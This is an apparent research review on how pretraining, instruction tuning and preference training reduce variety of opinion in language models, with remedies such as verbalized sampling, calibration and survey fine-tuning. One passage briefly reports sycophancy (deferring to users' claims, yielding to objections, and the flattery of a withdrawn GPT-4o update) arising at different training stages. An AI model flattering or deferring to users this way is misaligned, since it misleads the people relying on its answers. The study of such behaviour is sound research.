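Suppose 60 per cent of a group would call a comment toxic. A base model estimates 40 per cent half the time and 80 per cent the other half. Its bias is 0 and its variance is 400, so its average squared error is 400. A tuned model estimates 69 per cent half the time and 71 per cent the other half. Its bias is 10 and its variance is 1, so its average squared error is 101. A researcher who asks only once should therefore expect a much smaller squared error from the tuned model.

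Averaging k independent answers divides the variance by k but leaves the bias unchanged. With 100 answers from each model, the error of the average is 4 for the base model and just over 100 for the tuned one, so the base model is now far more accurate.

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in real models. They asked models what percentage of women would find each of 120 online comments toxic and compared the estimates with ratings by about 55 women per comment. The table gives their results on a scale from 0 to 1.

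| Model | Absolute bias, base | Absolute bias, tuned | Variance, base | Variance, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.009 | 0.098 | 0.033 | 0.001 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.017 | 0.092 | 0.008 | 0.0005 |

Tuning increased the bias to more than 9 percentage points and cut the variance by a factor of 33 in Gemma and 16 in Ministral. The tuned models still had the smaller total error on a single answer. Amin and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models more cautious about toxicity, but they call the comparison "soft evidence".

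The published bias is an average over all the comments. A base model that overestimated half of them and underestimated the rest by similar amounts would have a bias near zero and still be wrong about every comment. Averaging many of its answers might therefore help less than we would expect from these figures.

The variance in this study also differs from variety of opinion because it is the spread among repeated estimates of one percentage. Those estimates should ideally be identical, so less variance is an improvement, but the same reduction could be a loss among simulated people, who should vary as much as real people do. A study that reports only total error can't show which has happened.

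### Whether tuning narrows answers or selects a narrow voice

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the narrowness is already present in the base model, whereas most studies of variety attribute it to alignment tuning. They asked three base models to complete a metaphor about time. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help", 87 per cent of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same opening, 85 per cent of OLMo 3's metaphors and 76 per cent of Qwen3's compared time to a thief.

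The assistant's voice is therefore already narrow before tuning, and instruction tuning may reduce variety mainly by making the model use that voice all the time.

Fortier and colleagues also tested whether instruction examples can change which metaphor a model uses most. They tuned Llama 3.1 on about 1,000 examples and added one metaphor for each of five subjects. If the added metaphor was already the model's most common one, it appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of later answers. If it had ranked sixth, it appeared in 1 to 12 per cent. After training on an example that called time a sandwich, the model still called time a river in 48 per cent of its answers. But the model did adopt the sandwich metaphor when the example appeared five to seven times, so the researchers' conclusion that instruction tuning can amplify a favourite metaphor but not introduce one is too strong.

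A larger test with one-word answers supports part of their argument. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree" and recorded how often they gave the most common answer among 105 models. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 gave that answer 23 per cent of the time as a base model, 54 per cent after instruction tuning, 58 per cent after preference training and 57 per cent at the end of training.

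Parikh then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the most popular answers in each category. The base model ranked the most common answer first in 68 per cent of categories, as did the instruction-tuned model. Instruction tuning raised the probability of the most common answer without changing which answer ranked first.

The word "serendipity" was an exception. It was the most common reply across the 105 models when Parikh asked them to pick any word, but the OLMo base model never gave it in 199 attempts. After instruction tuning, it was the most frequent reply, at 14 per cent, so tuning can make an answer the most common one even if the base model rarely or never gives it.

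The stage with the largest effect can also change with model size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor of OLMo 2 models as they wrote stories. This is roughly the number of words a model might plausibly write next. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it fell by 42.3 per cent at instruction tuning and 20.5 per cent at preference training. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the drops were 14.9 and 25.6 per cent.

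### Comparing the studies by what they measured

The table groups the studies of training stages by what they measured. It leaves out comparisons of a base model with a finished assistant, such as the one by Amin and colleagues, because they cannot separate the effects of the different tuning stages.

| Study | Models | Quantity measured | Stage with the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahia and colleagues | OLMo 2, Pythia | Preference for stereotyped sentences | Pretraining |
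| Itzhak and colleagues | OLMo, T5, Llama 2, Mistral | Cognitive biases | Pretraining |
| Durmus and colleagues | One Anthropic family | Countries that the answers resemble | A stage before preference training |
| Ceron and colleagues | Olmo 3, Falcon2, Pythia | Stances on eight policy issues | Not separated |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Llama 3, Qwen3 | Stances on 11 topics | Instruction tuning |
| Ziaei | Tulu 3 70B | Spread of simulated survey answers | Instruction tuning |
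| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B | Variety of meaning | Mostly instruction tuning |
| Parikh | OLMo 3, Tulu 3 | Variety of one-word answers | Instruction tuning |
| Fortier and colleagues | OLMo 3, Tulu 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 | Similarity of open-ended answers | Pretraining, revealed by instruction tuning |
| *Beyond Surface Alignment* | OLMo 2 7B and 13B | Number of plausible next words | Instruction tuning at 7B, preference training at 13B |
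| Liu | Zephyr, Tulu 3 | Number of differently worded answers | Preference training |
| Robert Kirk and colleagues | Summarising models | Variety of summaries | Preference training |
| Murthy and colleagues | Five pairs of 7B models | Variety among simulated people | Preference training |
| Yao and colleagues | 13 models | Deference to claims and objections | Pretraining for claims, tuning for objections |
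| Yang and colleagues | SmolLM3, Olmo 3, Tulu 3 | Three forms of sycophancy | Stages before preference training |

In the two studies, pretraining mattered most for stereotypes and cognitive biases. Bhatia and colleagues combined several base models with two instruction sets, much as Itzhak and colleagues did, but found that stances changed with the instruction set. Because the designs are similar, the different results suggest that the cause depends on the behaviour. A model learns word associations from trillions of tokens, and instruction examples rarely contradict them. But the examples directly teach a model how to reply to contested questions, even if only by showing refusals.

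The evidence suggests that most of the loss of variety appears during instruction tuning, and that preference training adds to it in some models. Fortier and colleagues don't dispute this timing, but they disagree about the origin of the loss. Their results with base models are hard to explain if tuning creates all of the narrowness. However, they tested metaphors, and the metaphors a model uses most often for time may have little to do with how it answers survey questions.

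The studies that attribute the loss of variety to preference training mostly compared models before and after that stage alone. They therefore show that preference training reduces variety, but not that it does so more than instruction tuning. Liu compared both stages, but by the wording of the answers rather than their meaning.

Reinforcement learning does not always reduce variety further. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the last training stage of Olmo 3 Think has no penalty for moving away from the earlier model. The formula for preference training predicts severe narrowing without this penalty, yet variety rose slightly. This is probably because the stage rewards correct answers to checkable tasks, which does little to favor one opinion over another.

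Models' tendency to agree with users has no single source. Deferring to users' claims, giving in to their objections, and the flattery of the withdrawn GPT-4o update seem to have arisen at different stages of training.

### Why the stages are hard to separate

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Yahia and colleagues tested no model above 13 billion parameters, and the experiments with added metaphors used a single model with 8 billion. Parikh's results include a useful comparison between two much larger models, DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2, which share the same original pretraining. v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in only seven. Later training must have caused much of that difference.

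The line between pretraining and tuning is also unclear, because a recent base model may already have learned from assistant-style text, as Olmo 3's did. Qwen3's base model needed less prompting than the others to settle on a favourite metaphor, which Fortier and colleagues suggest may come from assistant-like text in its pretraining data. A base model's narrow assistant voice could therefore be copied from other companies' tuned models, in which case the narrowness of those models would still need explaining.

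Differences in prompting affect many comparisons between base and tuned models. In Parikh's study, the base models completed raw text, so part of the apparent change at instruction tuning was just the models learning to answer.

The leading companies don't publish their training data or copies of their models from each stage of training, so outside researchers have to assume that training affects GPT and Claude models in much the same way that publicly documented training methods affect smaller models.

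### An experiment that could measure the relative sizes

A better test would vary each stage independently. Researchers could pretrain models on two collections, one with the usual mix of web text and one balanced by region, after removing assistant-written text from both. They could then tune copies of each model on either one assistant's answers or many people's answers, and train those copies on either majority preferences or individual ratings. With eight combinations and three random seeds for each collection, the test would require six pretraining runs and produce 24 finished models.

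Every model should answer the same survey questions in the same plain-text format, and tuned models should also answer them in the chat format. The researchers would measure location error, spread within countries, stereotypes and sycophancy separately, because each may have a different main cause.

Suppose the spread ratios for two of the choices came out like this:

| Pretraining text | One assistant's answers | Many people's answers |
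|---|---|---|
| Usual web mix | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Balanced by region | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Changing the instruction data raises the ratio by 0.4 with either pretraining text, and changing the pretraining text raises it by 0.1 with either kind of instruction data. In this invented case, the instruction data has four times the effect of the pretraining text. If the lower left figure were 0.4, balanced web text would help only when the instruction examples preserved disagreement, and the size of each stage's effect would depend on the data used in the other.

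The results would apply only to the alternatives tested. Comparing two nearly identical instruction sets would make instruction tuning look unimportant, and comparing two nearly identical web collections would do the same for pretraining. The researchers should choose alternatives that developers could realistically use.

Itzhak and colleagues considered varying the pretraining text but judged it too expensive. A team could start more cheaply with the 25 models that Yahia and colleagues used to compare pretraining recipes. These have 1 billion parameters each and differ only in their pretraining data, so the team could tune all of them on the same two instruction sets. Models that small may be poor at answering surveys, but the experiment would show whether the effect of pretraining on stereotypes, stances and variety persists when the instruction data changes.

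## What attempts at correction achieve

A better prompt should bring back variety in opinion if alignment tuning only hides what a model has learned, but a model that never learned a group's opinions needs new data. Because each remedy acts on a different cause, its results are also evidence about the cause.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Verbalized sampling changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, rather than for one joke, then picks one at random or according to the stated probabilities. Zhang and colleagues, who also proposed typicality bias as a cause of narrowing, argue that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any prompt. When asked for one joke, it gives the most familiar one, but the most typical response to a request for several jokes with probabilities is a set of different jokes, whose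 probabilities may resemble those learned in pretraining.

In creative writing, asking a model for several answers with their probabilities made its answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in meaning. People rated the variety of the jokes at 3.01 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.83 for ordinary prompts. Most of that gain came from asking for a list, since lists of five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93. The probabilities mattered more for poems, which scored 1.90 with ordinary prompts, 2.07 when requested as a list and 2.39 when the list included probabilities.

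Zhang and colleagues also measured the variety of poems written by the Tulu 3 models after each stage of tuning. The base model scored 45.4 per cent. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8 per cent after instruction tuning and 10.8 per cent after preference training. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30 per cent after each stage. On this evidence, preference training hid variety that a prompt could recover, but about a third of the base model's variety was already missing after instruction tuning, even with verbalized sampling. The recovery may be overstated, because with verbalized sampling the model writes five poems in one reply and can avoid repeating itself.

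The method also restores the mix of answers found on the web, which differs from the mix in the population. The probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave for the names of US states closely matched how often each name appears in a large web collection. A prompt that worked equally well for opinions would restore the disagreement in the training text but also keep its Western lean.

Ziaei tried a similar prompt on survey questions. For each of 2,130 respondent-question pairs, GPT-4o assigned probabilities to the answer options, and a program used them to draw one answer at random.

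| Prompt for GPT-4o | Accuracy | Wasserstein-1 | Spread ratio | WEIRD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 51.2% | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Answer as a random member of the population | 45.2% | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| State a distribution, then draw from it | 39.5% | 0.57 | 1.34 | 1.32 | 1.35 |

When GPT-4o stated a distribution of answers instead of a single answer, the gap between WEIRD and other countries disappeared. On whether a man may beat his wife, the spread ratio rose from 0 to 1.02. GPT-4o had evidently learned that people outside the West disagree, even though its single answers did not show this. But it estimated poorly how much they disagree. On the importance of family, where nearly everyone gives the same answer, its answers had twice the human spread. Some of the loss in accuracy is unavoidable when answers are drawn at random.

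### Correcting the percentages afterwards

A researcher who has some real survey results can correct a model's percentages without changing the model. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) fitted regressions that convert the share a model gives to an option into the share that people gave. For instance, if people usually give 60 per cent to an option that the model gives 90 per cent, the regression would convert 90 per cent to about 60.

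The tests covered 15 models and three surveys, with a score of 100 for a perfect match. For the five main models, the correction raised the average score from 64.0 to 84.7 when the percentages were calculated from repeated single answers, and from 81.1 to 86.2 when the models stated them directly. In both cases, the prompts named a demographic group. One to ten example distributions could be enough to fit the correction.

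With prompts that named no group, nine of the 15 corrected scores on the World Values Survey were exactly 80.3, across four models. The most likely explanation is that the regression made no use of the models' output and gave every option about the same share. That may be why the correction needs so little data, and it would mean that part of the gain came from replacing an overconfident forecast with an even one. The method also adjusts each share the same way whichever option it belongs to, so it cannot detect when a model has favored the wrong one. It improved the match for some groups and worsened it for others.

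### Training on survey and experiment data

Text that names a group often comes from outsiders, whereas a survey table links the group directly to its members' answers. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four base models on such tables. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs of a US group and its distribution of answers. For each pair, training lowers

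KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

where pₖ is the share of the group that chose option k and qₖ is the model's probability for it.

On OpinionQA questions about topics absent from the training data, this training reduced the Wasserstein distance to real respondents' answers by 32 to 40 per cent, compared with the best prompt for each model. The paper's summary gives a figure of up to 46 per cent, which its table doesn't support. For the largest model, Llama 3 70B, the distance fell from 0.138 to 0.094. A fresh sample of real respondents would differ from the original by 0.031, so training removed about 41 per cent of the error above that level.

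The training also taught the models to use the group's name. Before training, naming an education level in the prompt did little to move Llama 2 7B's answers towards those of people with that education. Afterwards, its answers differed between education levels in much the same pattern as people's did, even for levels absent from its training data. This supports the view that missing links between groups and opinions cause part of the location error. More data should help further, but slowly. Suh and colleagues estimate that a dataset 25 times as large would reduce one model's distance from 0.096 to 0.07.

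Experiments are another source of training data. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled SocSci210, which contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 US experiments. They fine-tuned two models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 14B, with accuracy scored to give partial credit for near misses.

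| Method | Distance from human distribution | Accuracy for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| Prompt to reason first | 0.166 | 72.7% |
| Trained to imitate each person's answer | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| Trained with DPO on pairs of people's answers | 0.181 | 74.0% |
| Equal share for every option | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| Resampled human answers | 0.125 | – |

When prompted directly, the model matched the distributions of people's answers slightly worse than a guess that gave every answer equal probability. Training it to imitate people's answers closed about two thirds of the gap to the best achievable result. But asking the model to reason first, without that training, achieved 72 per cent of the same improvement, so much of the original error came from how the researchers had prompted it.

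The gains were larger when the test resembled the training data. For Llama 3 8B, imitation training reduced the distance by 30 per cent in new experiments, 44 per cent for new questions in familiar experiments, and 65 per cent when only the experimental condition was new. A researcher with pilot data can therefore expect a larger gain than one starting on a new subject. Training also improved the match by 28.5 per cent on average across demographic groups, but the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups shrank by only 10.6 per cent.

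The Centaur model of Binz and colleagues (2024) applies the same idea to psychology. Its training data, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Kolluri and colleagues note that Psych-101 lacks demographic information. Training on it could therefore teach a model how people decide, but not how decisions differ between the groups named in persona prompts.

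### When survey training narrows the answers

Ziaei trained the preference-tuned Tulu 3 70B on 100,000 answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey, then tested it on six other questions. Accuracy rose from 49.7 to 57.9 per cent, the highest of any model in the study. The answers also moved closer to people's overall, as the Wasserstein-1 distance fell from 0.69 to 0.55. But the spread ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50, and for Nigeria it was only 0.11.

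The training method can explain much of this. Ziaei used DPO, marking a respondent's own answer as preferred and a different answer from someone else as rejected. If 60 per cent of people with the same profile say yes and 40 per cent say no, "yes" is the preferred answer in 60 per cent of the pairs. For a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer, the DPO formula at β = 0.05, the value Ziaei used, raises the probability of "yes" to more than 99.9 per cent. The trained model would then almost never say no, even though "no" is the preferred answer in 40 per cent of the pairs.

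The temperature test supports this explanation. If Ziaei had lost the spread only by taking the most probable answer each time, random sampling should have restored it. Sampling at a temperature of 1, which uses the model's own probabilities, changed 3.7 per cent of the answers and raised the spread ratio from 0.50 to 0.51, because the model gave almost all the probability to a single answer on nearly every question. For a smaller Qwen model trained in the same way, sampling changed 7.1 per cent of the answers and left the Wasserstein-1 distance the same.

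Ziaei also tried replacing about one answer in 20 with an answer from a Qwen model that had no survey training. On the respondents held back for this test, the spread ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62, and Nigeria's rose from 0.13 to 0.36. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points. The wider spread is weaker evidence of recovered opinion than it appears, because a few arbitrary answers can restore much of it. If 95 per cent of answers on a ten-point scale are 1 and the other 5 per cent are 6, the standard deviation is already 1.09, more than half the Nigerian figure for the question about wife-beating. Ziaei calls the added model "unaligned", but it had been through instruction tuning. Mixing in a base model would better test whether the missing variety is present after pretraining.

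In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) found that models lost variety without preference training. They trained six small tuned models to imitate answers to the World Values Survey from 280 people in 14 countries. The models then answered the same questions as other respondents from those countries. Agreement with the real answers rose for every model, by up to 11.9 points. But the models' scores for how much answers differ between people from different countries fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11. Real respondents scored 37.9.

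Skobelev and colleagues found nearly the opposite with four small tuned models and three surveys. Before survey training, three of the models repeated answers far more often than people do. After about 3,000 training examples, the typical probability that two answers to the same question would match was within 10 per cent of the human figure for every model and survey. It was within 8 per cent when the researchers compared the models with people whose answers were not used in training. The total variation distance between the models' answers and people's also fell, from between 0.32 and 0.76 to between 0.06 and 0.11, so the models had learned which answers people give as well as how much those answers vary.

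Training on small amounts of data could make answers less varied. One Qwen model started with almost exactly the human rate of identical answers on a US survey, rose to 2.22 times that rate early in training, and returned to the human level only with more examples.

### One person's answer or a whole distribution

The training target does not seem to explain these conflicting results. Suh and colleagues trained on a group's percentages and Ziaei on individual answers, but Skobelev and colleagues also trained on individual answers. The two targets are in effect the same because, as in instruction tuning, a model that imitates many people's answers to the same prompt has the lowest loss when it reproduces their disagreement.

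This loss favours the full distribution of answers for each profile. Ziaei argues that it should make a model converge on the average answer, which would explain the lost spread, but that applies to training that minimises squared error. Training a model to predict only the group's most popular answer does remove disagreement, and Suh and colleagues mention this target as an alternative that others have used.

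In practice, individual answers may still be harder to learn from. The group descriptions in the study by Skobelev and colleagues each applied to many respondents, so the models were trained on different answers to identical prompts. Ziaei's 60-word profiles are much more specific, so a model has to infer the range of opinion from the answers of people with similar but not identical profiles.

The studies also differ in how they read the answers and whether they tested new questions:

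| Study | Training | Reading of answers | Test questions | Variety after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skobelev and colleagues | Imitate individual answers | Probabilities of the options | Seen in training | Near the human level |
| Zhang, Xu and Zhang | Imitate individual answers | Most probable answer | Seen in training | Much lower |
| Ziaei | Prefer one person's answer to another's | Most probable answer, then random samples | New | Lower |
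| Suh and colleagues | Match a group's percentages | Probabilities of the options | New | Not reported separately |

The first two studies used the same kind of target and tested familiar questions, so the way researchers read the model's answers is a likely reason for the different results. Suppose 60 per cent of people in one country and 55 per cent in another say yes to a question. A perfectly trained model would give "yes" those probabilities. If researchers take only its most probable answer, every simulated person in both countries says yes, whereas two real people, one picked at random from each country, would disagree 49 per cent of the time.

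This does not explain every result in *Aligned but Flattened*. When asked how far they trust people of another nationality, nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" for every persona, although 53.8 per cent of the real respondents chose "trust somewhat". A well-trained model would have given the majority's answer. Zhang, Xu and Zhang offer the interpretation that training confines cultural information to a small part of the model's internal activity. This would be easier to judge if they also reported the probabilities of the other options.

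Skobelev and colleagues support their result with a theorem. Let C be the probability that two independent answers are identical, which is Σ pₖ² for people and Σ qₖ² for the model. Then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

A model that comes close enough to the human distribution must therefore have about the right variety. After full training, the typical divergence was between 0.012 and 0.045, so C could differ by at most 0.11 to 0.21. The measured difference was 0.02 to 0.03. The theorem does not establish whether training will bring a model that close on a new question, and the surveys in this study included new respondents but no new questions.

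### Changing the training objective

Survey training repairs a finished model. Developers could also try to keep the variety during alignment tuning. Slocum and colleagues (2025), in work that Skobelev and colleagues describe, split the penalty used in preference training into two parts. The usual penalty is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = −Σ π(y) ln π₀(y) − H(π)

The first term keeps the model near its starting point, and the second rewards variety. If β is the weight on the first term and α the weight on the second, the best solution becomes

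π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y) / α)

When α equals β, this is the standard formula. Separate weights let developers move a model far from its starting point without making it give one answer almost every time. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of raters prefer an answer that the model initially gives 20 per cent of the time. Standard training at β = 0.1 raised the model's rate to 94 per cent. With α = 1 and the same β, the rate rises to only 57 per cent, close to the raters' split. The result still depends on who the raters are and which answers they saw.

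Another approach, Modular Pluralism by Feng and colleagues, preserves several views by training separate models on text from different communities and using another language model to combine their replies. Suh and colleagues found that it picked a group's most popular answer more often than a simple prompt did. But on OpinionQA, its distance from the group's full distribution of answers was 0.285, worse than the 0.178 from giving every option equal probability. Suh and colleagues suggest that the combining model was too certain of one option, which would mean it discarded disagreement that the separate models had kept.

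Rewards based on survey percentages can fail in a similar way. Ziaei trained a Qwen model with a reward equal to an answer's share among real respondents, divided by the share of the most popular answer. If 60 per cent say yes and 40 per cent say no, the reward is 1 for "yes" and 0.67 for "no". A model that answers in the human proportions averages 0.87, while one that always answers "yes" averages 1. Training lowered the spread ratio from 0.73 to 0.21. To preserve disagreement, the reward would have to depend on the whole set of answers instead of scoring each one separately.

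### Whether an assistant should repeat every common opinion

An assistant should not always match the opinions of a population. An accurate simulation of Kenya, for example, has to include people who condone wife-beating, but an assistant giving advice should not condone it at the same rate, and developers have good reason to train that answer out. Some differences that count as errors in a simulated survey are therefore deliberate and desirable in an assistant.

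Developers can give a model one behaviour for simulation and another for use as an assistant. Suh and colleagues, Skobelev and colleagues, and Ziaei all used LoRA, which trains only weights added to the model. In the study by Skobelev and colleagues, these came to less than 1 per cent of each model's weights. A researcher can load the added weights for a simulation and then remove them to restore the original assistant. Even with them removed, an assistant can report how Kenyans answered a survey without adopting any of the answers as its own.

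Separate training does not settle what an assistant should say by default about abortion or immigration, where many people hold each view. If it picked a view at random, in proportion to public support, its answers would stay varied across millions of conversations, but each user would hear only one side. Describing the main positions and how many people hold each would show every user the range of opinion.
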